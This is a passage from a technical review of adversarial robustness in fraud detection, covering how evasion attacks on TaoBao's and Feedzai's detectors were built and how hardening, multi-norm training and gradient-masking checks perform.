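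However, the comparison at the deployed threshold makes IFCM look somewhat stronger than it is. AIS often lowers scores further. With an L1 budget of 30, it cuts the original detector's AP to 0.238, while IFCM cuts it to 0.409. These figures also all describe the detector before hardening, and IFCM may miss more once the easy perturbations no longer work.

Part of IFCM's weakness comes from its use of derivatives. For an empty category, the derivative overestimates the effect of the first record on the network's input by about 44%, because the logarithm flattens as the count rises. For a category with 99 records, the error is below 1%. IFCM therefore favours empty categories somewhat too much.

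A slower attack can be weaker than a faster one. R3 takes more than 1,000 times as long as IFCM but succeeds less often with L2 budgets of 5 and 6. Guo and colleagues also adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack, a standard test for image classifiers. With an L1 budget of 30, it took 480 seconds per example and succeeded on 75.4% of the frauds with no prior interactions, 15 percentage points less than IFCM.

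Kireev and colleagues compared a greedy attack with an exhaustive search for the cheapest successful attack. The greedy attack changes one feature at a time, picking the change that moves the score most per dollar. This is the knapsack idea again, with money in place of the norm. At the median, the greedy attack cost the same as the cheapest one, but on average it cost 1.8 times as much, and in some cases more than 100 times as much. Keeping the 10 or 100 best candidates at each step, instead of only the best, did not increase its success rate.

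Guo and colleagues, by contrast, gained a lot from a more thorough search. The number of features may explain the difference. In the card-fraud data that Kireev and colleagues used, the attacker can change only three features, so there are few combinations for a greedy search to miss.

Even this greedy attack can take seconds and thousands of model calls per example, so Kireev and colleagues train with gradient steps within their weighted L1 set instead. The set includes some impossible changes, such as a payment made partly from each of two devices. Training on these may make the detector less sensitive to useful signals in order to resist attacks that cannot happen. IFCM has the opposite problem, since it adds only whole records but may miss the worst combination.

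### Attacks on tree models

IFCM and R3 cannot attack decision trees because trees have no useful gradient. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the amount exceeds 100. Its output can change only when an input crosses a threshold, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* instead uses attacks that work from the model's scores or decisions. AIS could in principle work too, since it only compares scores.

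These attacks often stop as soon as they succeed, so they must use the detector's own threshold. If the detector flags scores above 0.1 but the attack assumes the usual threshold of 0.5, the attack might stop once a fraud's score reaches 0.4. The detector would still flag the fraud, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the detector is robust. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem during training because IFCM keeps lowering the score until the budget runs out or no derivative is negative.

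Melo and colleagues compared several searches for Feedzai's boosted trees. All of them use only the model's scores.

- **Random search** generates many perturbations independently, each changing a few randomly chosen fields, and succeeds if any of them gets through. Melo and colleagues ran it for 500 iterations.
- **Stochastic coordinate descent** goes through the fields in random order. For each one, it tries every category or a grid of numerical values within the budget and keeps an improvement. It stops after a full pass with no progress. One version looks for the lowest score and another for the best ratio of score reduction to cost.
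- **Greedy search** tries all the fields before every change and makes the single best one. This takes more model evaluations per change.

Greedy search was the most successful at nearly every budget. The cost-efficient version of coordinate descent beat the plain version at most budgets, but both did worse than random search except at the largest budget. Random perturbations had little effect at TaoBao, but Feedzai's attacker can change only a few fields. Some of those changes, such as using a different card, are very effective on their own, so random search has a good chance of finding them.

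Shifting a transaction's time made the runs four times longer, so Melo and colleagues left time shifts out when comparing the searches but restored them for some training experiments. They could use a slower search than Guo and colleagues because they needed fewer examples. In their selected configuration, they attacked 5% of the training frauds each time the model had converged. If fraud was spread evenly over the 20 weeks of data, that is about 10,000 training examples per round, plus about 80,000 frauds in the validation set.

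An attacker who can inspect the trees can use faster methods. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, hardened a model that distinguishes handwritten twos from sixes. A tree model's score changes only at the thresholds in its trees, so an attacker needs to try only a limited number of values for each feature. Their training attack finds the best single-feature change by visiting each node of each tree at most once, makes that change, and repeats. It produced more than 11 million adversarial examples over 1,000 rounds of training.

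For testing, they used an exact solver that finds the smallest perturbation that fools the model. It worked well on the original trees, but on the hardened model it had not finished after a day. They then gave the solver the fast attack's answer as a starting point and took the best result after an hour. The result for the hardened model is therefore only an upper bound on the smallest successful perturbation.

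*Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes another way to speed up the search. Attacks on a given model tend to change the same small set of features, so later searches can focus on those. The set would presumably need updating during hardening, because hardening makes the model rely less on the features that attacks exploit.

These differences make it hard to compare the robustness of trees and neural networks, since a model may look more robust only because the attack is less suited to it. *FraudBench* accounts for this by treating the type of attack as a variable. It covers three model families and includes attacks with and without access to the model's internals.

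The norm used in the training attack also matters. Kantchelian and colleagues used an L0 budget, which let the attack change up to 28 of the 784 pixels by any amount. Compared with the original model, the hardened model withstood L0 attacks much better but could be fooled by smaller L1 and L2 perturbations.

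## Combining L1 and L2 attacks in one training loop

The hardened tree model is weak against attacks under other norms, which is a reason to train against more than one. Guo and colleagues trained TaoBao's detector against L1 and L2 attacks together. IFCM can produce both kinds, but the operator must still choose which perturbations to use in each training step. On images, this choice has changed clean accuracy by up to four percentage points.

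### The TaoBao algorithm

Training starts from random weights, so the hardened detector is a new network and not an adjusted copy of the original one. Each round works as follows:

1. Read a batch of transactions from the training data.
2. For each fraud in the batch, choose L1 or L2 at random, with equal probability.
3. Attack the fraud with IFCM under the chosen norm, using a budget of 30 for L1 or 6 for L2.
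4. Append the attacked copies to the batch, which keeps all its original transactions.
5. Adjust the weights once to reduce the loss on the enlarged batch.

The rounds continue until training converges. A batch of 500 has about 250 frauds, so adding one adversarial copy of each brings it to about 750 rows, with about 125 copies from each attack. On the original detector's schedule, each of the 1.5 million training frauds would appear about five times, with a new attack generated each time. About one fraud in 16 would be attacked under the same norm all five times, which hardly matters if similar frauds are attacked under the other norm.

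The loss for a benign transaction is the ordinary one. For a fraud, it is a weighted sum:

(1 − γ) · L(w; x, 1) + γ · L(w; x_adv, 1)

Here x is the fraud as recorded, x_adv is its attacked copy, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 the formula reduces to ordinary training, and with γ = 1 training uses only the attacked copies of frauds. The two weights add up to 1, so adding the attacked copies does not change how much each fraud counts in training.

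Guo and colleagues do not report the value of γ, the setting that most directly trades clean performance for robustness. (They report a parameter α of 0.01, but identify it as the regularization parameter, which discourages large weights.) Suppose a fraud scores 0.97 as recorded and 0.30 after the attack, which gives losses of 0.03 and 1.20. With γ = 0.5 the combined loss is 0.62. With γ = 0.1 it is 0.15, but the attacked copy still contributes 81% of it. Even a small γ can therefore have a large influence on training once the network detects the recorded frauds well. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose their own γ and might get a different result on clean data.

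The algorithm never attacks benign transactions, since a fraudster gains nothing by making an honest purchase look fraudulent. False alerts therefore add to the loss only on unmodified benign transactions. But attacked frauds keep the label "fraud" even if their browsing history now looks like an honest shopper's. To classify them correctly, the network has to rely more on features the fraudster cannot change, or on combinations of categories that honest shoppers rarely have. If neither is enough, the network will probably also raise the scores of some honest shoppers, and precision on clean data will fall.

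TaoBao adopted this procedure for its deployed detector at the Double 11 shopping festival of 2018.

### The stated objective and what the algorithm minimises

Guo and colleagues present the algorithm as a way to solve this problem:

min over w of E [ max over δ in Δ¹₃₀ ∪ Δ²₆ of L(w; x + δ, y) ]

Δ¹₃₀ is the set of perturbations within the L1 budget of 30, and Δ²₆ is the set within the L2 budget of 6. The attacker may use any perturbation in their union, Δ¹₃₀ ∪ Δ²₆, meaning any that fits at least one budget. The detector should perform as well as possible against the worst of these.

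The algorithm's objective differs from the formula's. Taken literally, the formula would also perturb benign transactions, and it has no term for frauds as recorded. The algorithm also chooses the norm at random, whereas the formula takes the larger of the two losses. Suppose that for a particular fraud the worst L1 perturbation causes a loss of 0.2 (a fraud score of 0.82) and the worst L2 perturbation causes a loss of 1.0 (a score of 0.37). The formula uses 1.0. A training step uses either loss with equal probability, so the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) accordingly treats random choice as a way to minimise the average loss over the norms.

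The two objectives can disagree about which detector is better:

| | Loss under L1 attack | Loss under L2 attack | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Detector B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Detector A has the lower average loss across the two norms, so training that picks the norm at random would favor it. But a fraudster who can choose the norm does more damage to A than to B.

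Because losses are never negative, the maximum of two losses is at most twice their average. If training brings the average close to zero, the maximum must be close to zero too. The choice between minimizing the average and minimizing the maximum matters when the detector cannot resist both attacks well at once.

At TaoBao the gap is probably much smaller than in the example, because the two budgets share so many perturbations. Against the original detector, IFCM reduced average precision to 0.409 under the L1 budget and 0.343 under the L2 budget. If both attacks cause nearly the same loss on a given fraud, the average loss and the maximum loss are nearly equal. These figures summarise the whole test set before hardening, though, so the effects of the two attacks could differ more on individual frauds.

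Even the union leaves out an attacker who uses part of the L1 budget and the remaining share of the L2 budget on the same transaction. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tested such mixtures on a CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 and L∞ attacks. Its accuracy was 61.1% when the attacker had to pick one norm per image and 58.0% when the attacker could mix them. At TaoBao, the restriction to whole records leaves even less room for mixing. Any such mixture of the two training budgets either fits within one of them or exceeds the L1 limit by at most three records.

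Under the same restriction, an L1 budget of 36 contains every perturbation in the union, so the operator could attack every fraud with that one budget instead of mixing norms. The disadvantage is that this larger set includes some perturbations outside both original budgets, such as 36 records in a single category. Guo and colleagues do not test this procedure. They also do not report a detector hardened against only one of their two norms, so we cannot tell from their results how much the mixing contributed.

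### Other ways to combine norms

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two strategies that run every attack on every example. The "max" strategy trains the network only on the perturbation that causes the highest loss, while the "avg" strategy trains it on all of them with equal weight. For the fraud with losses of 0.2 and 1.0, max uses 1.0 and avg uses 0.6 at every step, while random choice gives 0.6 only in expectation. Tramèr and Boneh consider the worst-case error more appropriate for security, because a real attacker can pick the most damaging perturbation.

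Running every attack makes computing time grow in proportion to the number of norms. At TaoBao, either of these strategies would have to run both versions of IFCM, which takes 0.228 seconds per fraud, while choosing one at random takes 0.114 seconds on average. The original schedule implies 7.5 million attacked copies, and generating them one at a time would take about 20 days with both versions or ten with random choice. Processing them in batches should shorten both times.

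Image-classification researchers call this random choice of norm stochastic adversarial training, a name from *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020). That paper's version picks one norm for a whole batch. TaoBao's earlier version picks one for each fraud, so nearly every batch contains both kinds of attack, and the weights are less likely to alternate between defending against L1 and L2 attacks.

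Separate attacks have a weakness of their own, according to Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. Each one follows a single norm from start to finish and cannot take advantage of the others. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds one perturbation in small steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation.
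2. Take a trial step for each norm. The L∞ step changes every pixel by the same amount, the L2 step follows the gradient itself, and the L1 step changes only the pixels with the largest derivatives.
3. If a trial step has left its own budget, move it back to the nearest point inside.
4. Keep the trial step with the highest loss and continue from there.

An attack might take an L1 step and then an L2 step. Because the norms share one gradient computation, training against three norms takes about twice as long as training against one, rather than three times as long.

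This idea should be easy to adapt to TaoBao. The L1 and L2 versions of IFCM compute the same gradient and differ only in how they choose the next category, so a combined attack could compare their choices after each record.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, save time by leaving out the L2 attack. They reason that a linear classifier's decision boundary is flat, so if no L1 or L∞ perturbation within budget can cross it, no weighted average of such perturbations can either. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, these averages include every perturbation with an L2 norm of up to about 0.62, which is more than the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Neural networks are not linear, but in Croce and Hein's experiments L2 robustness followed the same rule fairly well.

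Extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT) runs either the L1 or the L∞ attack on each batch, so it takes about as much computation as training against a single norm. When fine-tuning an existing network, it more often chooses the attack to which the network is currently less robust. On CIFAR-10, three passes through the training images made a network that was already robust to one norm robust to L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, one pass was enough. Fine-tuning a network that had received only ordinary training worked poorly and led to low clean accuracy, so an operator probably could not use E-AT fine-tuning to harden a detector trained only on clean data.

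Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, also train on two norms, but they select the pair whose budgets enclose the largest volumes. With the usual budgets, these are again L1 and L∞. They run both attacks on each image and train on the more damaging result, as in the max strategy, with two additions:

- A penalty applies when the network's predictions for the two attacked copies differ, on images that it classifies correctly under the attack it already resists. This discourages it from gaining robustness to one norm by losing robustness to the other.
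- A copy of the network trains on clean images alongside. After each pass through the data, they compare how clean and adversarial training have changed each layer. Where the two changes point in broadly the same direction, they mix part of the clean change into the network, and elsewhere they discard it.

RAMP's second addition is meant to protect clean accuracy, and it takes little extra time. On an 18-layer network, the clean pass took 6 seconds and the adversarial pass took 78. Overall, RAMP takes longer to train than E-AT but less time than max.

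### The cost in clean accuracy on images

The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10, using the same 18-layer network. The budgets are 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Union accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under all three attacks. The RAMP row comes from Jiang and Singh, and the others come from Croce and Hein, who measured the times while fine-tuning. In the same setting, training against L∞ alone took 151 seconds per pass.

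| Method | Perturbations used in training | Clean accuracy | Union accuracy | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | One of the three norms | 83.9% | 40.4% | 161 |
| Average | All three | 84.6% | 40.1% | 479 |
| Maximum | The worst of the three | 80.4% | 44.0% | 466 |
| MSD | One, built from the worst step each time | 81.1% | 43.9% | 306 |
| E-AT | L1 or L∞ | 81.9% | 42.4% | 160 |
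| RAMP | The worse of L1 and L∞, plus the two additions | 81.2% | 44.6% | Between E-AT and maximum |

Random choice and the average give about three to four points higher clean accuracy than the maximum and MSD, but their union accuracy is lower by about the same amount. Jiang and Singh attribute the lower clean accuracy of worst-case training to the difference between worst-case examples and clean data. If fraud detectors behave the same way, TaoBao's random choice gives better clean performance but somewhat less robustness than worst-case training would.

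That pattern does not hold well on a larger network. Croce and Hein also trained a 28-layer network that reaches 94.4% accuracy on clean images without any defence. With multi-norm training, its clean accuracy was 80.5% for random choice, 82.0% for the average, 80.1% for the maximum, 81.0% for MSD and 79.1% for E-AT. Random choice does slightly worse than MSD here. Every method loses between 12 and 15 points, which is far more than the 3-point gap between the best and worst methods.

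Combining norms also does not cause most of the loss. The same network reached 87.8% clean accuracy when trained against L2 alone, 83.5% against L1 alone and 81.9% against L∞ alone. Adding the other two norms to L∞ training changed clean accuracy by between +0.1 and −2.8 points. At these budgets, L∞ training lowers clean accuracy the most, and TaoBao does not use L∞.

The size of the budgets has a larger effect than the method. Jiang and Singh trained the 18-layer network with the max strategy at other budgets, keeping the L1 budget at 12:

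| L2 budget | L∞ budget | Clean accuracy with the max strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2/255 | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 8/255 | 80.4% |
| 1.5 | 8/255 | 74.6% |

At the largest budgets, E-AT's clean accuracy was 83.5%, almost nine points higher than max's. But its union accuracy was 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for max, because L2 attacks had become the most damaging and E-AT doesn't train on them. A method can therefore keep high clean accuracy simply because it fails to defend against the strongest attack.

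Rankings by robustness also depend on how well researchers tune each method. On CIFAR-10, with nearly the same budgets, Maini and colleagues measured a union accuracy of 34.9% for max and 47.0% for MSD, while Croce and Hein found the two practically equal. In Maini and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, max exceeded 40% union accuracy with only a tenth of the training settings they tried, while MSD exceeded 50% with about 40% of them. The clean accuracies are more consistent. Maini and colleagues report 81.0% for max, 84.6% for avg and 81.1% for MSD on CIFAR-10, all within a percentage point of Croce and Hein's later figures.

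### Multi-norm training in 2025 and 2026

*Generalist++* (2025) uses avg, MSD, E-AT and RAMP as baselines. Its "union" robustness figures are not comparable with those above because it defines the term as the average of L∞ and L2 accuracy. *S2O* (2026) extends RAMP with a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights and claims the highest union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets.

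*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), which compares optimizers, still picks one norm at random for each batch. Its ImageNet experiments combine L∞ and L1.

*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each image to a suitable mixture of several specialised networks. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reports a union accuracy of 39.65%, compared with 35.84% for MSD, and a clean accuracy of 73.58%, also higher than its competitors'. If the result holds up, better designs can improve both union and clean accuracy. But resisting several norms is still difficult. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR, the same method has a union accuracy of only 18.23%.

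The gap between average and worst-case accuracy is also large in practice. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, and found that their average accuracy over the norms was 11.2 points higher than their worst-case accuracy. An operator who both trains on and reports an average could miss a weakness of that size.

### Why fraud data may behave differently

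Much of the difficulty with images comes from a conflict between L1 and L∞ attacks. Tramèr and Boneh prove that this conflict can be unavoidable, using an artificial dataset with two classes, −1 and +1. One strong feature equals the correct class most of the time. Many weak features are each only slightly correlated with the class but are informative together. An L∞ attacker can shift all the weak features a little, which reverses their combined evidence, but cannot flip the strong one. An L1 attacker can use the whole budget to flip the strong feature, but that budget is too small to shift all the weak ones. A classifier therefore has to rely on the strong feature to resist L∞ attacks and on the weak features to resist L1 attacks. For suitable budgets, they show that any classifier's average error under the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than guessing.

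TaoBao has no L∞ attack, and its L1 and L2 budgets share so many perturbations that a defence against one should help against the other. The two budgets therefore do not place the same conflicting demands on the detector.

The training procedures also differ. As their formulas are written, max, avg and MSD train only on attacked images, from every class. TaoBao keeps the original record of each fraud in the loss (unless γ is 1) and does not perturb benign transactions. Its detector can also rely on features the attacker cannot change, which an image classifier lacks because the attacker can raise or lower any pixel.

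TaoBao also has far more training data than CIFAR-10, with 3 million transactions compared with 50,000 training images. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) trained image classifiers against several norms at once and found that more examples, or a stronger signal in each example, reduced both clean and robust error. However, Feedzai's detector lost clean performance despite also having a large training set.

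Hardening could reduce clean-data performance more for fraud detectors than for image classifiers. One reason is that TaoBao's training data is half fraud, while fraud is rare in its test data. The detector described earlier catches 890 of 1,000 frauds with 110 false alerts. If hardening made it flag another 0.3% of the 30,000 benign transactions, it would raise 90 more false alerts on the test data, and its precision would fall from 0.89 to 0.82. The same change would barely affect the loss on a balanced training set.

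## Testing robustness with stronger attacks and larger budgets

A loss on clean data is worth accepting only if adversarial training makes the detector much harder to fool. Guo and colleagues tested TaoBao's hardened detector against IFCM, the fast attack used in its training, and against slower attacks that were not. They also raised the L1 budget from its training level of 30 to 50, and the L2 budget from 6 to 7.

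### TaoBao's average precision under attack

On clean data, the original detector had an AP of 0.892 and the hardened one had an AP of 0.890. The table gives the lowest AP under any attack at each budget, with the attack that produced it in brackets.

| Budget | Most records allowed | Original detector | Hardened detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, q = 10 | 10 | 0.726 (AIS) | 0.879 (IFCM) |
| L2, q = 4 | 16 | 0.570 (AIS) | 0.877 (IFCM) |
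| L1, q = 20 | 20 | 0.434 (AIS) | 0.876 (AIS, IFCM) |
| L2, q = 5 | 25 | 0.344 (AIS) | 0.876 (IFCM) |
| L1, q = 30 | 30 | 0.238 (AIS) | 0.875 (AIS, IFCM, R3) |
| L2, q = 6 | 36 | 0.205 (R3) | 0.875 (R3) |
| L1, q = 40 | 40 | not tested | 0.873 (R3) |
| L2, q = 7 | 49 | not tested | 0.875 (AIS) |
| L1, q = 50 | 50 | not tested | 0.859 (R3) |

At the training budgets (L1 with q = 30 and L2 with q = 6), the original detector loses about three quarters of its AP, while the hardened detector's AP falls by 0.015. Most of that drop comes from the first ten records, which lower AP from 0.890 to 0.879, and the next 30 lower it by only another 0.006. Perhaps a small group of frauds can be detected only from their browsing history, and a few records are enough to hide them.

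The agreement between the attacks is also encouraging. The hardened TaoBao detector shows no sign of the failure seen in the CIFAR-10 network that resisted only the attack it was trained on. Against the original detector with 30 records, AIS pushed AP 0.171 lower than IFCM did, but the hardened detector's AP ends at 0.875 under AIS, IFCM and R3.

### How far the larger budgets go

L1 budgets of 40 and 50 let the attacker add 10 and 20 more records than in training. Raising the L2 budget q from 6 to 7 increases the largest possible number of records by only 13, from 36 to 49. Every perturbation within the L2 budget of 7 also fits within the L1 budget of 50, so the L1 test covers everything the L2 test could find.

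That makes it odd that R3 lowers AP to 0.859 at the L1 budget of 50 but only to 0.877 at the L2 budget of 7. If R3 had put its 50 records in 50 different categories, leaving one out would have made the perturbation fit the L2 budget, presumably with nearly the same effect. Either the damaging perturbations put several records in the same category, or R3 searched badly under the L2 budget. The first possibility would be a real weakness, because IFCM probably spread its records across many categories during training. AIS and IFCM did not find it, since they lower AP only to 0.873 and 0.876 at the same L1 budget.

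Under R3, AP falls by 0.014 between 40 and 50 records, more than it falls between 10 and 40. This could be the start of a steeper decline, but the tests stop at 50 records.

Fifty records is also a modest number for this kind of fraud. More than half of the benign buyers with any history have over 100 interactions, and 39% of the frauds with some history have over 300. Some of those interactions may be ordinary shopping by people hired to make fake purchases, but a determined service could probably build up a blank account well beyond 50 records. A test with 200 records, close to the benign average of 208, would have been more informative.

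Guo and colleagues did not test the original detector at the larger budgets, but this matters little. The perturbations that cut its AP to 0.205 contain at most 36 records, so an attacker with an L1 budget of 40 or 50 or an L2 budget of 7 could also use them. A competent attack at any of these budgets would therefore do at least as much damage.

More importantly, they report attack success rates at the deployed threshold only for the original detector. AP depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose an attack lowers every fraud's score from 0.97 to 0.88, and every benign transaction scores below 0.8. The frauds still rank first, so AP remains 1, but a detector with a threshold of 0.9 goes from catching every fraud to catching none. TaoBao's scores cannot separate the classes this well, since the clean AP is below 0.9. Still, the operator can't tell from an AP of 0.875 under attack how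 many frauds get through at the threshold in use.

### Why an attack should never raise average precision

Some of the hardened detector's results look too good. Guo and colleagues report 55 AP figures for it under attack, one for each combination of attack and budget. Seventeen are above the clean value of 0.890, and the highest is 0.902. An attack that only lowers fraud scores cannot raise AP.

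If an attack changes only frauds and raises none of their scores, it cannot increase average precision (AP). AP is the average of the precisions at each fraud. The precision at the k-th highest-scoring fraud is k / (k + bₖ), where bₖ is the number of benign transactions that score above it. The attack leaves benign scores unchanged and cannot raise the k-th highest fraud score, so for every k, bₖ cannot fall and the precision cannot rise.

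In the earlier example of five transactions, the frauds rank first, second and fifth, for an AP of 0.87. If an attack pushes the second fraud below both benign transactions, the frauds rank first, fourth and fifth. The precisions are then 1/1, 2/4 and 3/5, and AP falls to 0.70. To increase AP, the attack would have to raise the last fraud's score enough to move it past a benign transaction.

The figures above 0.890 therefore come from attacks that made some frauds look more suspicious. The one-step attack gives 0.902 with 40 records. It uses a single gradient and never checks whether the score has fallen. With ten records it lowers AP to 0.882, but its estimate gets worse as the number of records grows. The other cases come from the adapted image attacks and R3, which all round a continuous solution to whole records. R3 gives 0.894 and 0.895 at L2 budgets of 4 and 5. Hardening may also have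 contributed, because it showed the network many frauds with artificially added browsing. As a result, added records that do not look like real shopping may now raise the fraud score.

No fraudster would use a perturbation that raises the score, and every budget allows the attacker to change nothing. A careful tester would therefore keep the lowest score found for each fraud, including its unperturbed score and the results of every attack at that budget or a smaller one. Robust AP calculated from these scores can be much lower than the AP under any single attack. Suppose two frauds rank above one benign transaction:

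| Attack | Ranking | AP |
|---|---|---|
| None | fraud 1, fraud 2, benign | 1.00 |
| Attack A, which only works on fraud 1 | fraud 2, benign, fraud 1 | 0.83 |
| Attack B, which only works on fraud 2 | fraud 1, benign, fraud 2 | 0.83 |
| The better attack for each fraud | benign, fraud 1, fraud 2 | 0.58 |

Guo and colleagues report results for each attack separately, so the lowest AP they report is an upper bound on robust AP. For the hardened detector at an L1 budget of 50, that bound is 0.859. The true value would be lower if different attacks worked on different frauds, or if all the attacks missed the worst perturbations.

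### Checks for gradient masking

Attacks can miss the worst perturbations because of gradient masking, where a model looks robust only because its gradients are a poor guide for the attack. For instance, if the score is flat around a transaction, the derivatives are close to zero and don't reveal a steep drop a few records further on. Guo and colleagues chose adversarial training partly because they believed, citing Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), that it does not cause gradient masking. That assumption does not always hold, since the image classifiers that suffered catastrophic overfitting had all gone through adversarial training.

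A standard check is to plot performance against the budget. A larger budget gives the attacker more options, so a working attack should do more damage, and a curve that flattens early needs an explanation. In *Foe for Fraud*, for example, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attacked a logistic regression model for card fraud with a one-step method that moves every feature by the same amount ε. Recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56 at ε = 2.2 and stayed there however large ε became. They concluded that the attack has a maximum effectiveness, possibly because large perturbations make the transactions unrealistic.

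That explanation cannot be right for logistic regression, which computes its score from a weighted sum of the features. If the attack moves each feature by ε in the direction that lowers the sum, the sum falls by ε times the total of the absolute weights. The fall grows in proportion to ε, so at a large enough ε the model misses every fraud and recall drops to zero. The plateau must come from the way the attack or the test works. One possibility is numerical rounding. When a fraud's score is so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, the gradient of the loss is zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

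The curve for TaoBao's hardened detector is also nearly flat, possibly because the attacker cannot change prices or suspicion scores. Even unlimited browsing might not hide a fraud that these features reveal. Training a detector without any browsing counts would test this explanation. Browsing could not affect such a detector, and an AP close to 0.875 would explain the flat curve. Guo and colleagues do not report this comparison, so we cannot tell from their budget curve whether masking is present.

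Another check is to use an attack that needs no gradients, such as AIS. If misleading gradients weaken the attacks that rely on them, AIS should do better. The hardened detector's AP under AIS is never more than 0.003 below its AP under IFCM, so it passes this check on TaoBao.

AIS and IFCM share a weakness that limits the check. Both start from the recorded transaction, change one or two records at a time, and stop when no available change seems to help. Both would miss a set of 20 records that lowers the score only when all 20 are present. Starting the search from many random perturbations would reduce this risk.

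Gradient-free attacks can also give very different results. Zeng and colleagues attacked boosted trees trained on a public card-fraud dataset. PR-AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack, which uses the model's scores to guide random changes, and 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions. The comparison is rough, because the test set has only about ten frauds and HopSkipJump may have made larger changes. Even so, testing with Square Attack alone would have made the trees look fairly robust.

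The most demanding check is an adaptive attack, which is designed around how a particular defence works. Against TaoBao's hardened detector, such an attack might concentrate records in a few categories or copy parts of the browsing histories of honest shoppers who bought similar goods. The tests include no adaptive attacks. AIS and R3 respond to the weights of the detector they attack, but they use the same search whether or not that detector has been hardened. TaoBao has used the hardening procedure for its deployed detector since 2018, so real fraudsters have had the chance to adapt, but the study does not report how they fared.

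Serious gradient masking therefore seems unlikely at TaoBao, mainly because of the AIS results, but the tests do not rule it out.

### How validity rules change the result

A test can also make a model look weaker than it is if it includes perturbations that no fraudster could carry out. TaoBao's attacks mostly avoid this problem because they add only whole browsing records and leave the other features unchanged. The platform's experts reviewed a sample of the perturbations and confirmed that a malicious service could produce them.

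Zeng and colleagues measured how much such rules matter. They ran the same gradient attack under four sets of conditions, which they call protocols:

- Unconstrained (A): the attack may change any feature within the budget.
- Filtered (B): the attack runs without rules, and the tester then discards every invalid record.
- Repaired (C1): after each step, the attack corrects the record so that it obeys certain rules.
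- Repaired and masked (C2): the attack also leaves alone all features that a real attacker could not change.

The target was a small neural network with no defence. The attack took ten steps within an L∞ budget of 0.1 on the preprocessed features. Each cell in the table gives the PR-AUC, followed in brackets by the number of test records that changed the model's prediction and were valid. The counts are averages over three runs.

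| Dataset | Clean | Unconstrained | Filtered | Repaired | Repaired and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (loan defaults) | 0.308 | 0.105 (3.7) | 0.306 (3.7) | 0.105 (2,071.0) | 0.105 (2,832.3) |
| IEEE-CIS (online fraud) | 0.433 | 0.075 (0) | 0.433 (0) | 0.079 (93.7) | 0.412 (4.3) |
| Sparkov (simulated card fraud) | 0.626 | 0.005 (0) | 0.626 (0) | 0.440 (17.0) | 0.501 (13.0) |

On the Lending Club data, filtering leaves 3.7 valid successful attacks, while an attack that follows the rules from the start finds 2,832.3 with the same budget. The difference comes largely from a formula that links the monthly instalment to the loan amount, the interest rate and the term. A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332. If the attack lowers the amount to $9,500 but leaves the instalment unchanged, the record is invalid and the filter discards it. The repair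 step instead sets the instalment to $316, so the record stays valid and the attack can continue. Filtering therefore measures how often an attack that ignores the rules happens to produce valid records, which is weak evidence of the model's robustness.

Masking gives the attacker fewer options, yet on Lending Club it increases the number of valid successes from 2,071 to 2,832. In the repaired attack, a reported 73.2% of the changed predictions belonged to valid records, which implies about 2,830 changed predictions in total. With masking, about 2,832 changed, all of them on valid records. The mask therefore hardly affected how often the attack fooled the model, but it probably protected fields such as the number of open accounts, which may not exceed the total number of accounts.

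The PR-AUC does not show this difference because the attack has already driven it as low as it can go. With a default rate of 20%, a ranking that puts every default below every repaid loan has a PR-AUC of about 0.107, which is effectively the reported 0.105, allowing for rounding in the default rate. The counts are also imperfect because they include changes of prediction in either direction. Some of the 2,832 may be sound loans that the model now predicts will default, which does not help an attacker.

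On IEEE-CIS, masking has the opposite effect and cuts the number of valid successes from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues conclude that on this dataset the network relies on features the attacker cannot change. This resembles the innocent explanation for TaoBao's flat budget curve.

The small L∞ budget may also make the repaired attacks on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov too weak. The preprocessing gives each category its own column, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the rest. With a budget of 0.1, the attack can lower the 1 only to 0.9 and raise a 0 only to 0.1. The repair step then sets the largest value back to 1, which always restores the original category. Unless the preprocessing also rescales these columns, the attacker cannot switch to another type of card, although real fraudsters can.

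Which model looks best can depend on the protocol. Under an unconstrained Square Attack on IEEE-CIS, the neural network has the highest PR-AUC (0.109) and boosted trees the lowest (0.037). After filtering, the trees have the highest (0.548) and the network the lowest (0.432). But the network's filtered score is almost identical to its clean PR-AUC of 0.433, so the filtered ranking seems to reflect clean performance more than robustness.

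### The objection that fraud is not small noise

An attack that obeys the rules still makes small changes to a row of numbers. Paladini, Monti and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano object in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* that evasive frauds do not arise this way. A fraudster chooses the amount and time of a bank transfer, but not the aggregate features that the bank computes from it.

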